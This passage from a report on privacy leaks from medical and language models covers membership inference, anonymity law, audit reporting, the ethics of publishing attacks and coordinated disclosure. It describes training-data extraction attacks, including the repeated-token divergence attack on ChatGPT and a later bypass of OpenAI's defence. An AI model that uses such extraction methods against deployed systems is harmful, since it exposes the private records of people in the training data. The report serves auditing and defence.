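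### Limiting access

Access limits work quite well against extraction. Suppose the report-writing model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a given passage on each try, so an attacker needs 693 tries for an even chance of getting it. If the hospital allows each user 50 reports a day, those tries take two weeks, and the hospital can watch for someone who keeps sending the same prompt. An attacker who had downloaded the weights might need only minutes. An attacker with many accounts could get round the limit, so the hospital should know who its users are.

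Limiting the number of queries does little to prevent membership inference. Knolle and colleagues queried the target only once per X-ray in their attack on public X-ray models. Returning only a diagnosis, without probabilities, helps more because LiRA and RMIA both need the model's confidence. An attacker can still learn something about membership by altering an X-ray slightly and watching when the diagnosis changes.

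The hospital could also give the weights to a few other named hospitals under a contract that forbids them to attack the model or share it further. This reduces the number of people who could try to extract training data and gives the hospital someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the model leak less.

### When the law counts a model as anonymous

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data, which is information about identifiable people. It doesn't restrict the release of an anonymous model. Publishing the weights of a model that isn't anonymous means publishing personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis, and the conditions for health data are especially strict.

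The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets the test that national regulators should apply. A model is anonymous if the likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training set is "insignificant", whether they extract it from the model itself or get it through queries, even by accident. The Board doesn't put a number on "insignificant", but the likelihood must be that low "for any data subject", so a hospital can't rely on a low average if a few patients are badly exposed.

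Regulators must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, along with the time and money an attacker would need and what else the attacker may know. A public model therefore needs to be more resistant to attack than a model that only employees can use. Cleaning up a model's outputs may reduce the risk from queries, but the EDPB notes that it may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

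The opinion names the attacks that a developer might test:

- membership inference;
- attribute inference, which guesses a missing detail of someone's record;
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training data;
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which try to rebuild training examples from the model's outputs or parameters.

Passing such tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the hospital claims anonymity but can't document effective measures, a regulator may conclude that it has failed its duty of accountability. A clinic that adopts the model should check that the hospital trained it lawfully.

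In advice published in July 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, expects developers to analyse whether their model is anonymous and to test it with attacks where memorisation is a real possibility. It also accepts that a product built around a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside the GDPR if tested safeguards make it very unlikely that users could obtain personal data. So a filter can help keep a hosted service outside the GDPR, even though it would give no protection once the weights were public.

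The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also says that models may contain personal data. The test in its anonymisation guidance of March 2025 is whether the chance of identifying someone is sufficiently remote. One way to check is to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone but starts with no special knowledge. This intruder would have little success identifying patients from the X-ray classifier, but the hospital also has to consider insurers and relatives, who may already have a patient's X-ray.

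In EDPS v SRB (2025), the EU's highest court accepted that whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 follow this approach, so the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The consultation on the draft ran until the end of October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines should also affect AI models, because Opinion 28/2024 tells regulators to use the Board's latest guidance on anonymisation.

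This could help a hospital that shares its model with one research group, if the group has no patient files and no realistic way to get them. It helps much less when the weights are open, because anyone who has the files can download the model.

The European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR itself in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would have written a similar approach into the legal definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states' position of October 2026 instead keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 privacy amendments proposed there. The existing definition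 still applies for now, and a hospital shouldn't plan a permanent release around a change that may never be adopted.

### How UK secure research environments check models

Some British institutions already have a procedure for this decision. A secure research environment is a closed computer system where approved researchers analyse sensitive records, such as those of NHS patients. They can't copy anything out themselves; staff check every result first and might refuse a table in which one cell describes only two or three patients. A trained model is harder to check, because nobody can tell whom it exposes by reading its parameters.

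GRAIMATTER, a project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations for such checks in 2022. SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit that grew out of this work, automates part of the job. A check goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers say at the start that they want to take a trained model out, so that staff can plan the tests and keep suitable data for them.
2. The toolkit examines the type of model and its settings. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new patient by finding similar old ones, fails immediately because it contains the training records. A decision tree is risky if some of its branches end in a single patient.
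3. The toolkit attacks the model with membership and attribute inference. Its methods include LiRA and a cheaper "worst-case" attack, which gives the attacker real examples of the model's answers on members and non-members.
4. A member of staff reads the results and decides whether to release the model, ask for changes or refuse.

The most useful part for other developers is that someone other than the person who wants to publish decides whether to release the model. A hospital could do this without new software by giving the decision to its data protection officer or to another hospital. The toolkit itself best suits fairly small models, particularly those trained on tables of data, and won't replace the extraction tests that a language model needs.

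### A worked decision for the X-ray classifier

All the figures in this table are assumptions. The hospital has audited its classifier, retrained it with a guarantee of ε = 2 per patient, and audited it again.

| | Original model | Retrained with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the training data | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.95 | 120 | 0 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 2% | 0.3% |
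| Pneumonia cases missed per 1,000 | 200 | 240 |

The hospital first asks what an attacker would gain from the original model. Suppose an insurer has X-rays of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. The attack correctly flags 20 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 9 other people, so 69% of its flags are right. The likely harm is small, because the insurer learns only that these people had an X-ray at a large general hospital, which it probably already knew from the files it used.

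An attacker could recognise 120 patients quite reliably, and the model has to pass the EDPB's anonymity test for every one of them. The hospital would struggle to argue that the original model is anonymous, so it shouldn't publish those weights unless its lawyers find a sound basis for publishing personal data. Deleting those patients' records and retraining might well expose other patients.

The private version has a much stronger case. Its guarantee caps every patient's attack AUC at 0.88 and every patient's TPR at 0.74% when the FPR is 0.1%, even against attacks not yet invented. But it misses 40 more pneumonia cases per 1,000. A clinic that has no other help may be far better off with a slightly worse model than with none, but the extra missed cases are a serious drawback for a hospital that could use the original.

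The hospital could therefore reasonably publish the weights of the private version, if it does acceptably on rare diagnoses. It could keep the original on its own server and offer access to hospitals that have signed a contract, returning only a diagnosis. Keeping the original on a server doesn't make it anonymous, so the hospital still needs a legal basis for running it, but the hospital can switch it off.

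If every patient in the training data had come from an HIV clinic, the hospital should make a different decision from the same figures. Suppose an attacker thinks a man is 10% likely to be in the training data. With ε = 2, the private model could raise that to 45%, and being in the data would now mean having HIV. With ε = 0.5, it could raise it only to about 15%, but the model would miss more pneumonia. If it missed too many cases to be useful, the hospital should keep both versions in-house.

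## Publishing the results so that outsiders can check them

A clinic that downloads the hospital's classifier doesn't have the training records, so it can't repeat the hospital's audit and has to rely on what the hospital publishes. Published results may also be used in court. Cooper and colleagues point out that litigants now often cite papers on memorisation, and don't always ask whether the evidence supports their claims.

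### What Google has published

Google has published similar memorisation tests for several generations of its models, so its reports are a good example of what outsiders get to see.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of hosted models, describes two tests. The first is the usual 50-token extraction test, which Google ran on more than 700,000 training documents, counting both exact copies and near copies (up to 10% edit distance). The rates appear only in a chart with a logarithmic scale, so readers can see that they are much lower than for earlier models but can't read off precise values.

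Google then ran an automatic detector of personal information on the memorised outputs and found none. The detector ignores context and raises many false alarms, so Google expects it to overcount. But the result also depends on how many memorised outputs were searched. If the memorisation rate were 0.01%, there would be only about 70, and finding nothing in 70 outputs would be compatible with personal information in 4% of all memorised text. The whole sample is a better basis for comparison. Finding none in 700,000 suggests that this test would extract personal information from fewer than about 4 documents in a million, which is a low rate but could still mean up to about 4,000 leaks in a billion documents.

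Developers should publish counts as well as percentages, so that outsiders can check what each percentage is a share of. For example, *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that 0.00026% of memorised data, or about one in 385,000, contained lower-severity personal information. Unless Google found at least 385,000 memorised passages, the percentage must be a share of something else.

The second Gemini test used the divergence attack, which had extracted training text from ChatGPT. The attacker repeats one token many times in the prompt, which can make a chatbot stop behaving as usual and produce unrelated text. Google tried 125 different tokens, 30 times each. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of what they then produced matched training data, often boilerplate code or web content. If the 0.2% is a share of outputs, only four or five outputs matched.

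Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) applies the 50-token test to open-weight models and also reports finding no personal information in the memorised outputs, but it doesn't give the sample size. Near copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a report that counted only exact matches would have missed most of the memorisation. *Gemini 2.5* calls near copies a less severe form of memorisation. That may be fair for a novel, but an output that reveals a patient's HIV diagnosis does the same harm if it differs from the original by one comma.

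Both reports show rates falling from one generation to the next, and *VaultGemma* attributes the decline to changes in architecture and training recipe. A rate measured on a uniform sample can also fall because the newer training data contains less repetition, so the trend doesn't show that a text repeated ten times is any less likely to leak.

More recent publications disclose less. Google released the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports no memorisation test or rate, only that Google filtered the training data to reduce the risk of "recitation" and to remove certain personal information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives no memorisation result either, although Google trained the model partly on data from users of its products. Google may well have tested both models without publishing the results, but nobody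 can tell from a description of filtering how much a model still leaks.

Google's *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations*, an undated web page, refers readers to the Gemini 2.5 report for information on memorisation. But Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards that the company published or updated in 2026, and a result for Gemini 2.5 is weak evidence about any of those models.

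Google isn't the only developer to have published such tests. The Gemma 3 report cites Meta's report on Llama 3 as another example.

### What a reader needs in order to judge a claim

The table lists seven things that a report on leaks should include and compares them with the contents of the Gemini 2.5 report, one of the more detailed ones.

| What to report | Why it matters | In the Gemini 2.5 report |
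|---|---|---|
| Model version | Further training can change what leaks | Names the models, but not whether Google ran the 50-token test before or after chat training |
| Privacy unit | A count of passages can hide how many people are exposed | Counts outputs |
| How the tester chose the records | A uniform sample mostly misses repeated text | Over 700,000 documents from different sources; no separate sample of repeated text |
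| Number of attempts | One greedy attempt can miss text that sampling would extract | Not stated for the 50-token test; 3,750 prompts for the divergence attack |
| Controls | Some matches are just predictable text | None described |
| Results per person | An average can hide a few badly exposed people | None |
| Uncertainty | A zero from a small sample proves little | No margin of error in the text |

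Google refers readers to an earlier Gemini report for its method, so some of the missing details may be there.

The hospital could fit all seven into one paragraph about its report-writing model. With invented figures, it might report that it tested the exact weights offered for download and scored every passage in the notes of all 20,000 training patients, prompting the model with the 50 tokens before each passage. For 60 patients, at least one passage specific to them had more than a 0.1% chance of being generated in a single try. None of the 2,000 patients held back from training had such a passage. Zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, or 30 in 20,000, so predictable text could plausibly explain about 30 of the 60 cases, but not all of them.

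The hospital can publish these counts without publishing the passages or identifying the patients.

### Internal and outside audits

A developer's own team can run the best tests, since it has the records and controls the training. But it also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it usually wants to release the model. An outside auditor is more independent but can do much less without the developer's help:

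| What the auditor has | Which leak tests are possible |
|---|---|
| A chat window | Trying prompts such as the divergence attack, usually without knowing whether a match was in the training data |
| The weights | Calculating the probability of any text, but still guessing which texts the developer used |
| The weights and all the training data | A full extraction test, including repeated text |
| The same, plus a random group of held-back records | Sound controls and membership tests, with results per person if the records show who they belong to |
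| A say in the training run | Canaries, and a valid lower bound on ε |

Projects that publish their training data let anyone run a full extraction test without asking permission. This let Cooper and colleagues test OLMo 2 on Wikipedia pages they knew were in its training data. They have also released their code, but copyright prevents them from sharing the books they used in other experiments, so they link to public-domain books that work with the same code. A hospital can't share its patients' notes either, but it could publish its test code with invented notes, so that others can at least check that the code works.

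When the training data is secret, outsiders have trouble even choosing what to test. EU law requires a public summary of the training data for models like Gemma 4. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, graded Google's summary in *Gemma 4* (2026) and gave it 59.5% for transparency overall, but only 6.9% for the section on public datasets. The form asks for a list of large public datasets, but Google named only broad sectors such as education and government. Testing for ordinary users' chat data is even harder. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google doesn't disclose which sources of user data it trains its flagship model on.

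Outside testing of a model may not cover leaks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google paid independent groups to test the model for several weeks and write their own reports. They could turn off the safety filters, but they had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers. Google's examples of what the groups tested for are autonomous systems, societal risks, cyberattacks and weapons, including biological ones, but not memorisation. The groups also tested an early version rather than the final one, which would be a serious weakness in a leak test because a model can memorise more in its last weeks of training.

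A reader who learns that outside evaluators had "deep access" to a model should ask whether they could search the training data, whether they had held-back records and the final version of the model, and whether they were free to publish a bad result. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities might have excellent access and never run a leak test.

Developers can also divide the work with outsiders. In the GPT-2 attack, outside researchers collected suspicious outputs and OpenAI checked them against its training data, so the researchers never needed a copy of the data. For other risks, a Google team separate from the model's developers runs some of the safety tests before release and keeps its individual prompts secret, so that the developers can't train the model to pass. A hospital could similarly have someone outside the project choose the canaries and keep the list.

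### Committing to a test in advance

Even an honest developer can be tempted to report whichever test came out best. *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, a proposal from May 2026, would have developers register their test plans before running the tests, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. It covers models trained with differential privacy. A claim such as "ε ≤ 2" has an exact meaning for these models, but there are no agreed rules for claims about what an attack found. The proposal gives the example of VaultGemma, where Google's test found no memorisation but a different test by Diwan and colleagues found plenty.

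The procedure would work like this:

1. When the developer releases a model, it signs a digital document called a receipt. This identifies the model and states the guarantee, the privacy unit and the details of training needed to check the calculation of ε.
2. In the same receipt, the developer lists the tests it accepts as fair attempts to refute its claims. For each test, it states what the attacker knows, how the auditor should choose the records, how many queries the auditor may make and what result would count against the claim.
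3. An outside auditor runs one of these tests and signs a second receipt, which includes a digital fingerprint of the first so that nobody can later change the claim unnoticed. The auditor has to declare any departure from the agreed test.
4. A program displays the receipts together. It never displays "passed". It might show a lower bound of 1.4 ± 0.2 beside a claim of ε ≤ 2 and leave the judgement to the reader.

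The scheme distinguishes lower bounds on ε from "leakage evidence", such as extracted text, which usually can't contradict the guarantee by itself. The author concedes that outsiders could currently produce only leakage evidence about a model like VaultGemma, because they had no influence over its training run.

One objection is that developers will register tests they know they can pass. The program would reject a test that needs private data, because auditors must be able to obtain or construct everything a test requires. But a developer could also allow too few queries. If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a phone number on each try, an auditor limited to 100 tries has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The author replies that the receipt displays the limit prominently, so competent readers can see that the test is weak. If a developer lists several weak tests and omits the strong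 ones, the program shows what is missing. These replies are reasonable as long as experts read the receipts, but a clinic choosing a model may notice only that a receipt exists.

According to the proposal, "the hardest" objection is that no developer will sign. The first reply is that signing takes little work, because a company like Google already publishes most of the information, and one registered test would add about a paragraph. The second is that regulators, competitors or customers might press developers to sign. A similar public registry for differentially private data releases gained about 40 entries in its first year. That is mildly encouraging, but a company that publishes no leak results has little reason to sign a document designed to help others refute its claims.

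Pre-registration could also help a developer dismiss a real leak. If Google had registered only its own test, Diwan and colleagues' result would not have counted as a test of the registered claim. Yet a leaked phone number does the same harm whichever test finds it. Registered tests should therefore be a minimum, and other evidence of leaks should still count against the developer. In the VaultGemma dispute, Google could have avoided much of the confusion by stating prominently that it had found no memorisation *in a uniform sample*.

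Registered tests can also become outdated. Under the proposal, a developer remains bound by the version of a test it registered. It may add a newer version later but doesn't have to, even if the model's weights are open. A company can replace a hosted model without telling anyone, so the receipt has to explain how auditors can tell which version they are testing.

The hospital could use the same idea for a model without differential privacy by sending another hospital a dated copy of its test plan and leakage limit before the audit. If the limit was 20 exposed patients and the audit found 60, the hospital could not quietly switch to an easier test.

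## Whether publishing attack methods helps attackers

Every leak test in the preceding sections is also an attack. Researchers know the risk but have published the methods openly, often with working code. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) presents a stronger way to recover recognisable training information, such as faces, from a model. It concedes that such attacks can also help an adversary, but argues in its defence that existing tests substantially underestimate how much models leak.

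The case for publishing rests on four claims:

1. Developers can't fix a leak they can't measure.
2. A developer has the training data and can retrain the model, so a new method helps it more than it helps an outsider.
3. A capable attacker would find the method anyway.
4. Secrecy protects developers from scrutiny.

The case for holding back rests on four others:

1. Nobody can patch weights that people have already downloaded.
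2. Ready-made code lets less skilled people attack.
3. The people who would be harmed have no say in the decision.
4. Some attacks are so cheap that the developer's advantage nearly disappears.

### What developers gain

The claim that published attacks help developers measure leaks is mostly right. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that detects two to three times as many training records as existing methods. A hospital that had audited its report-writing model with the older attacks could have missed more than half of the records that the new one finds. Researchers could in principle tell only developers about such a method. That might work for a handful of large companies, but any hospital with a graphics processor can train a classifier, and nobody has a list of all the developers.

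Publishing attacks can also lead developers to add protections they don't need. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that most attacks seem less effective in the real world than the research suggests. He thinks EU rules wrongly treat releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data. He thinks this may lead developers to adopt differential privacy, which he says can cut accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The chest X-ray classifiers in the earlier example lost much less accuracy, though their privacy guarantee was weak.

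The size of the developer's advantage depends on the method. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that membership tests are sound when the tester can repeat the training with and without a given record. A developer can do this, but an outsider usually can't. Canaries are useful only to someone who can influence the training data. LiRA requires many reference models, which is practical for an attacker targeting a small X-ray classifier but not a large language model.

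Other methods require almost no resources. Knolle and colleagues attacked public X-ray models with one downloaded reference model, and anyone with access to a chatbot could copy the kind of prompt that made ChatGPT produce training text. The developer can still check a match against the training data, while an outsider who extracts a phone number may have to call it to confirm that it is real.

A method meant for audits can also become part of a more harmful attack. The GPT-2 attack used simple membership scores to choose which generated texts to check, so a better membership test could help someone find more memorised text. Researchers should ask what someone without the training data could do with a method, even if they designed it for audits.

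### Who is left exposed

Outside auditors depend on published methods. The basic extraction test was public, so Diwan and colleagues could show that VaultGemma reproduces repeated text, even though Google's own test had found nothing. Regulators and funders use this research too. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, asked how to stop generative models from leaking people's genetic data. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists the paper on extracting text from ChatGPT among its examples of relevant research. Confidential briefings could give officials the same methods, but patients and journalists would still have to trust the developer's claims.

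Publishing an attack method is harder to defend when a model's weights have been released, because warning the hospital that released them does little for patients whose data is in copies other people have downloaded. But if researchers stay silent, other hospitals will keep releasing models with the same weakness.

Publishing an attack method puts some patients whose data is in existing models at greater risk to protect patients whose data will be in future ones. This seems worthwhile when most of the affected models are still to come, but not when the method works only on a single old model that many people have copied, because later developers would learn little from its publication.

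Neither group of patients has a say in whether an attack is published. The paper on the window-based attack follows the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer security research, and lists the people whose data is in training sets among those the work could affect. But the researchers weighed the harms and benefits themselves, and researchers benefit from publishing. A hospital could ask patient representatives before publishing an attack on medical models. It should also ask them before keeping one secret, since future patients have no say in that decision either.

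### Pooled DNA: a historical test

Geneticists had a similar argument in 2008. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points where people commonly differ, called SNPs. Many researchers posted summary results online, such as how common each variant was among the patients, because they assumed that nobody could identify an individual from averages.

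Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. Their test needs the person's own DNA profile. For each SNP j, let Yⱼ be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the person has no copies of a variant, one or two. Let Mⱼ be the variant's frequency in the study and Popⱼ its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test calculates

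Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

A participant's own DNA pulls the study's frequencies slightly towards their own values, so Dⱼ is on average a little above zero. The test then divides the average of D over all s SNPs by its standard error:

T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

A large T suggests that the person took part in the study. In a study of 100 people, one person has only a tiny effect on the frequency of each variant. If a variant has a frequency of 40% and the person has two copies, their presence raises its expected frequency in the study to 40.6%, while chance alone typically shifts it by about 3.5 percentage points. But chance shifts tend to cancel out over many SNPs. With 50,000 independent SNPs, the noise in the average falls to about 0.015 points, so even an average effect of 0.3 points is easy to detect.

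Homer and colleagues tried to identify the contributors to laboratory mixtures of DNA from 41 to more than 200 people. They identified every contributor and wrongly flagged nobody. They were mainly interested in forensics, since many people may leave DNA on the same surface at a crime scene, but they also warned that people who took part in a study could be identified from its summary results. They put software for the test online with the paper.

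According to Scudellari's *NIH reins in genome access*, the paper's senior author, David Craig, had worked with NIH early on to assess the implications. On August 25, 2008, four days before the paper appeared, NIH removed summary results from its public databases. Researchers could still use them, but had to apply and agree to protect confidentiality. The Wellcome Trust's consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also took data down. In a fact sheet, NIH (2008) said that it knew of no misuse, and that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 of the person's genetic variants (SNPs). In a policy statement, NIH (2008) said that people outside research were unlikely to obtain such profiles at the time, but that it expected access to the technology to grow.

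Participants gained some protection, but some of the results that could expose them stayed available. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Johnson, Leslie and O'Donnell, 2011) examined 643 studies, of which 144 had originally offered results for at least 500 SNPs. By July 2010, 35 of the 144 had tightened access and none had loosened it, but 84 still offered their results freely or through a journal subscription. In several cases, other research groups had obtained results and published large numbers of them. According to *Differentially private genome data dissemination through top-down specialization*, a later attack could work from the fairly small set of statistics that papers routinely print.

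The paper also showed that researchers had been promising participants more privacy than they could deliver. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) set out five responses. The geneticist George Church wanted researchers to stop promising anonymity and recruit people who understood that their data would be public. Martin Bobrow, another geneticist, preferred to keep the restrictions for now and make it clearly illegal to re-identify participants.

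Scientists had used the open results to check findings from other studies, build comparison groups and develop new methods. Now they had to apply for NIH's data and state a specific purpose. Church argued that restrictions tend to exclude the people most likely to see something new, such as computer scientists from outside the original field. In comments from 2017 compiled by NIH (2022), Jeffrey Barrett of the Sanger Institute called the benefits of open access "enormous" and the idea of an attacker using someone's DNA this way "far-fetched". The loss to research is hard to measure because nobody records the studies that researchers decided not to start.

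Most of the 109 respondents in that consultation were researchers or research organisations, with only a few patient groups and Native American bodies. One researcher wrote that he had the impression participants want scientists to use their data widely. He may well be right, but participants were hardly represented among the respondents.

In 2018 NIH announced that it would reopen most summary results, and it began doing so in May 2019. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) explains that institutions can still restrict results from sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or people with rare or stigmatised conditions. A draft NIH policy (2025) gives summary results as an example of data that typically shouldn't need controls.

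In one of the five responses, an international genomics consortium observes that basic statistics should have predicted Homer's result, yet it had gone "completely unrecognised". If a whole field of statistically trained researchers could overlook the problem, attackers might have overlooked it too. The claim that attackers would find any method even if it weren't published is therefore too confident. It is more plausible for a small improvement to a well-known attack such as LiRA than for a kind of leak nobody has thought of.

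The worry that ready-made code helps attackers has less support. Homer's software was available from the start and many results remained public, yet no wave of known misuse followed. Anyone who wants to attack a machine-learning model can already use the auditing tools discussed earlier or look up methods in OpenDP's public catalogue, the *Privacy Attacks Repository*. AI coding tools can also turn many published descriptions into working programs. Withholding code should therefore make little difference unless the attack is hard to build from its description.

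Overall, the episode supports publication. Homer and colleagues exposed a false assumption, and much of the harm to research came from restrictions that lasted ten years. But NIH could remove files from its own servers, and few outsiders then had the DNA profiles needed for the attack. When a hospital releases a model, it can't recall downloaded weights, and an insurer may already have the patient's X-ray it would need.

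NIH has been cautious again with generative models. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) barred researchers from sharing models trained on its restricted genetic data except with other approved users, and from keeping them after a project ends. NIH later described this as a temporary pause. It had no planned date for revisiting its restrictions in 2008, and setting one would be useful this time.

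### Looking for real misuse

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal, insurer or other malicious user using membership inference or training-data extraction to harm the people in a model's training data. The record for genetics is similar. In NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, two senior officials wrote in 2018 that they knew of no reported case of anyone using summary results to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show it was possible.

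Counts of incidents can overstate misuse if nobody checks who carried out the attacks. OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* records the study by Knolle and colleagues as an AI incident in which harm had already occurred, in an explanation marked as AI-generated. The only attackers were the researchers.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that misuse isn't happening, because misuse would be hard to notice. A membership test can take a single ordinary query to a hosted model, and an attack on downloaded weights gives the developer no record of it.

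Suppose each misuse has a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. After 300 cases, there would be a 5% chance that none had become public. If the chance were 50%, five cases would be enough to make at least one report 97% likely. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent blackmail or public dumps of extracted records, which victims would notice, but weak evidence against quiet use by insurers or employers.

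Attackers may also have easier options than attacking a model. Knolle and colleagues note that medical data is a key target for cybercriminals. A thief who breaks into a hospital's database gets whole records, while a membership test usually gives one uncertain fact. If hospitals secure their databases better, attacks on models could become more attractive.

Some attacks may be impractical. Domingo-Ferrer compares rebuilding an unknown record through repeated membership tests to guessing an encryption key. If the record contains 64 bits of information or more, trying every possibility is infeasible. This is a good argument against the idea that membership tests alone could reconstruct a patient's whole file. The argument is weaker when an attacker already has most of the file and wants to know which of eight diagnoses completes it, since that takes only eight tests. It also doesn't apply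 to memorised text that a language model produces when prompted.

If these attacks rarely work in practice, publishing them does little harm, but developers also have less need to test for them. Publication carries more risk and more benefit for the few patients who are highly exposed.

### Partial publication

Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

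| Option | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Test the method only on public or artificial data | The research itself exposing private records | Others using the method on private models |
| Mask extracted text in the paper | Readers learning someone's details from the paper | Readers with the same model and prompt extracting them again |
| Publish the method first and the code later | Unskilled attackers starting at once | Skilled people writing their own code |
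| Give the tool to the model's owner first | Attacks on a hosted model before the owner can act | Attacks on copies of open weights |

Testing on public data is common and costs little. The window-based attack was tested on an artificial text collection and public texts such as Wikipedia articles. The researchers also tested defences, including differential privacy, which gives developers some to try against the attack. But using public data can still do harm, because public face datasets show real people. Results on public data may also be a poor guide to medical models, as the contrast between skin images and ordinary photographs showed.

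Researchers who extract private text from a model should routinely mask it when they publish. If the model has open weights, they must also withhold the exact prompt, because anyone could use it to extract the same text. An independent reviewer can check the unmasked results so that readers don't have to rely entirely on the researchers.

Delaying publication of an attack method helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. The owner of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it, but when a model's weights are already public, a long delay mainly keeps other developers from learning about the attack.

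Telling the owner before publishing worked for Homer and NIH because a few institutions held much of the data and could act quickly. It works less well for a general method that affects thousands of models. An owner might also try to suppress an embarrassing result, so the researcher should set a publication deadline at the start.

If the hospital's auditors discovered a new attack, they could publish the general method, demonstrate it on public X-rays, and release the code after the owners of affected hosted models have had time to respond. They should withhold any list of exposed patients and any prompt that extracts a real person's notes from a model already in circulation. Other hospitals need the method to test their own models, but they would learn almost nothing from a prompt that reveals a particular patient's diagnosis from a particular model.

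## Reporting a leak and handling the personal data it exposes

Suppose the hospital has put its report-writing model online, and a doctor at another clinic asks it about a new X-ray. The answer includes a stranger's name and an HIV diagnosis. The doctor can't tell whether the details are made up or memorised from the training data, and may now hold part of someone's medical record.

To report training-data leaks, AI researchers have borrowed a routine from software security called coordinated disclosure. The finder first tells the party responsible for the flaw, then publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. The routine works less well for training-data leaks than for software flaws, partly because it gives no role to the person whose data leaked.

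### What to do after finding a leak

1. Save the prompt, the output, the date and the exact model version, then confirm the leak with as few queries as possible. It is reasonable to repeat the prompt two or three times, and to try an unrelated prompt to see whether the model gives everyone the same name. Failing to reproduce the leak proves little, because the model may produce the text only once in a hundred tries. The hospital can search its own training data, so the doctor needs only enough evidence for a credible report.
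2. Keep one encrypted copy of the output. Pasting it into a search engine, a translation service or another chatbot passes the patient's data to one more company.
3. Tell the developer privately. The first message can describe the leak with the name masked and ask for a safe way to send the full text. It should also say whether anyone has already made the leak public, because that affects how urgent it is.
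4. Agree on a date for publication. Researchers usually allow 90 days. Without a date, a developer could put off the repair indefinitely.
5. Test the repair with several variations of the original prompt.
6. Publish the finding with identities masked, and leave out any prompt that still extracts a real person's details.
7. Delete the text once the developer has identified it and nobody needs it as evidence.

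### The ChatGPT leak

The best-documented example began in July 2023, when Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper and noticed that ChatGPT responded strangely to a certain kind of repetitive prompt. The team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, says nobody understood what this meant until they compared the outputs with a public dataset.

| Date | Event |
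|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Nasr notices the odd behaviour |
| 31 July | The team finds long stretches of the output in the Pile |
| Early August | Other people independently discover the same behaviour, without realising that the text is training data |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of its paper |
| 28 November | The team publishes, 90 days later |
| 24 January 2024 | Engineers at Dropbox, a file-storage company, report a way round OpenAI's defence |
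| 29 January | Dropbox finds that OpenAI has extended the defence |
| 19 March | Dropbox publishes with OpenAI's permission |

According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, $200 worth of queries extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, or about two cents each. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, a Bitcoin address and personal details of dozens of people. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained memorised examples. These outputs all came from the attack, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see someone's phone number.

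The team couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so it compared the outputs with about nine terabytes of public web text on its own computers. This method missed many matches. Of 494 outputs that the researchers also searched for by hand on Google, 150 were on the web but only 70 were in the team's collection. An offline search is better for privacy, though, because it doesn't send thousands of people's details to a search company.

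The researchers knew on 31 July that the model was producing training data, and a short warning that day would have given OpenAI another month's notice. They waited until they had a draft paper, while other people were already discussing the model's odd behaviour in public.

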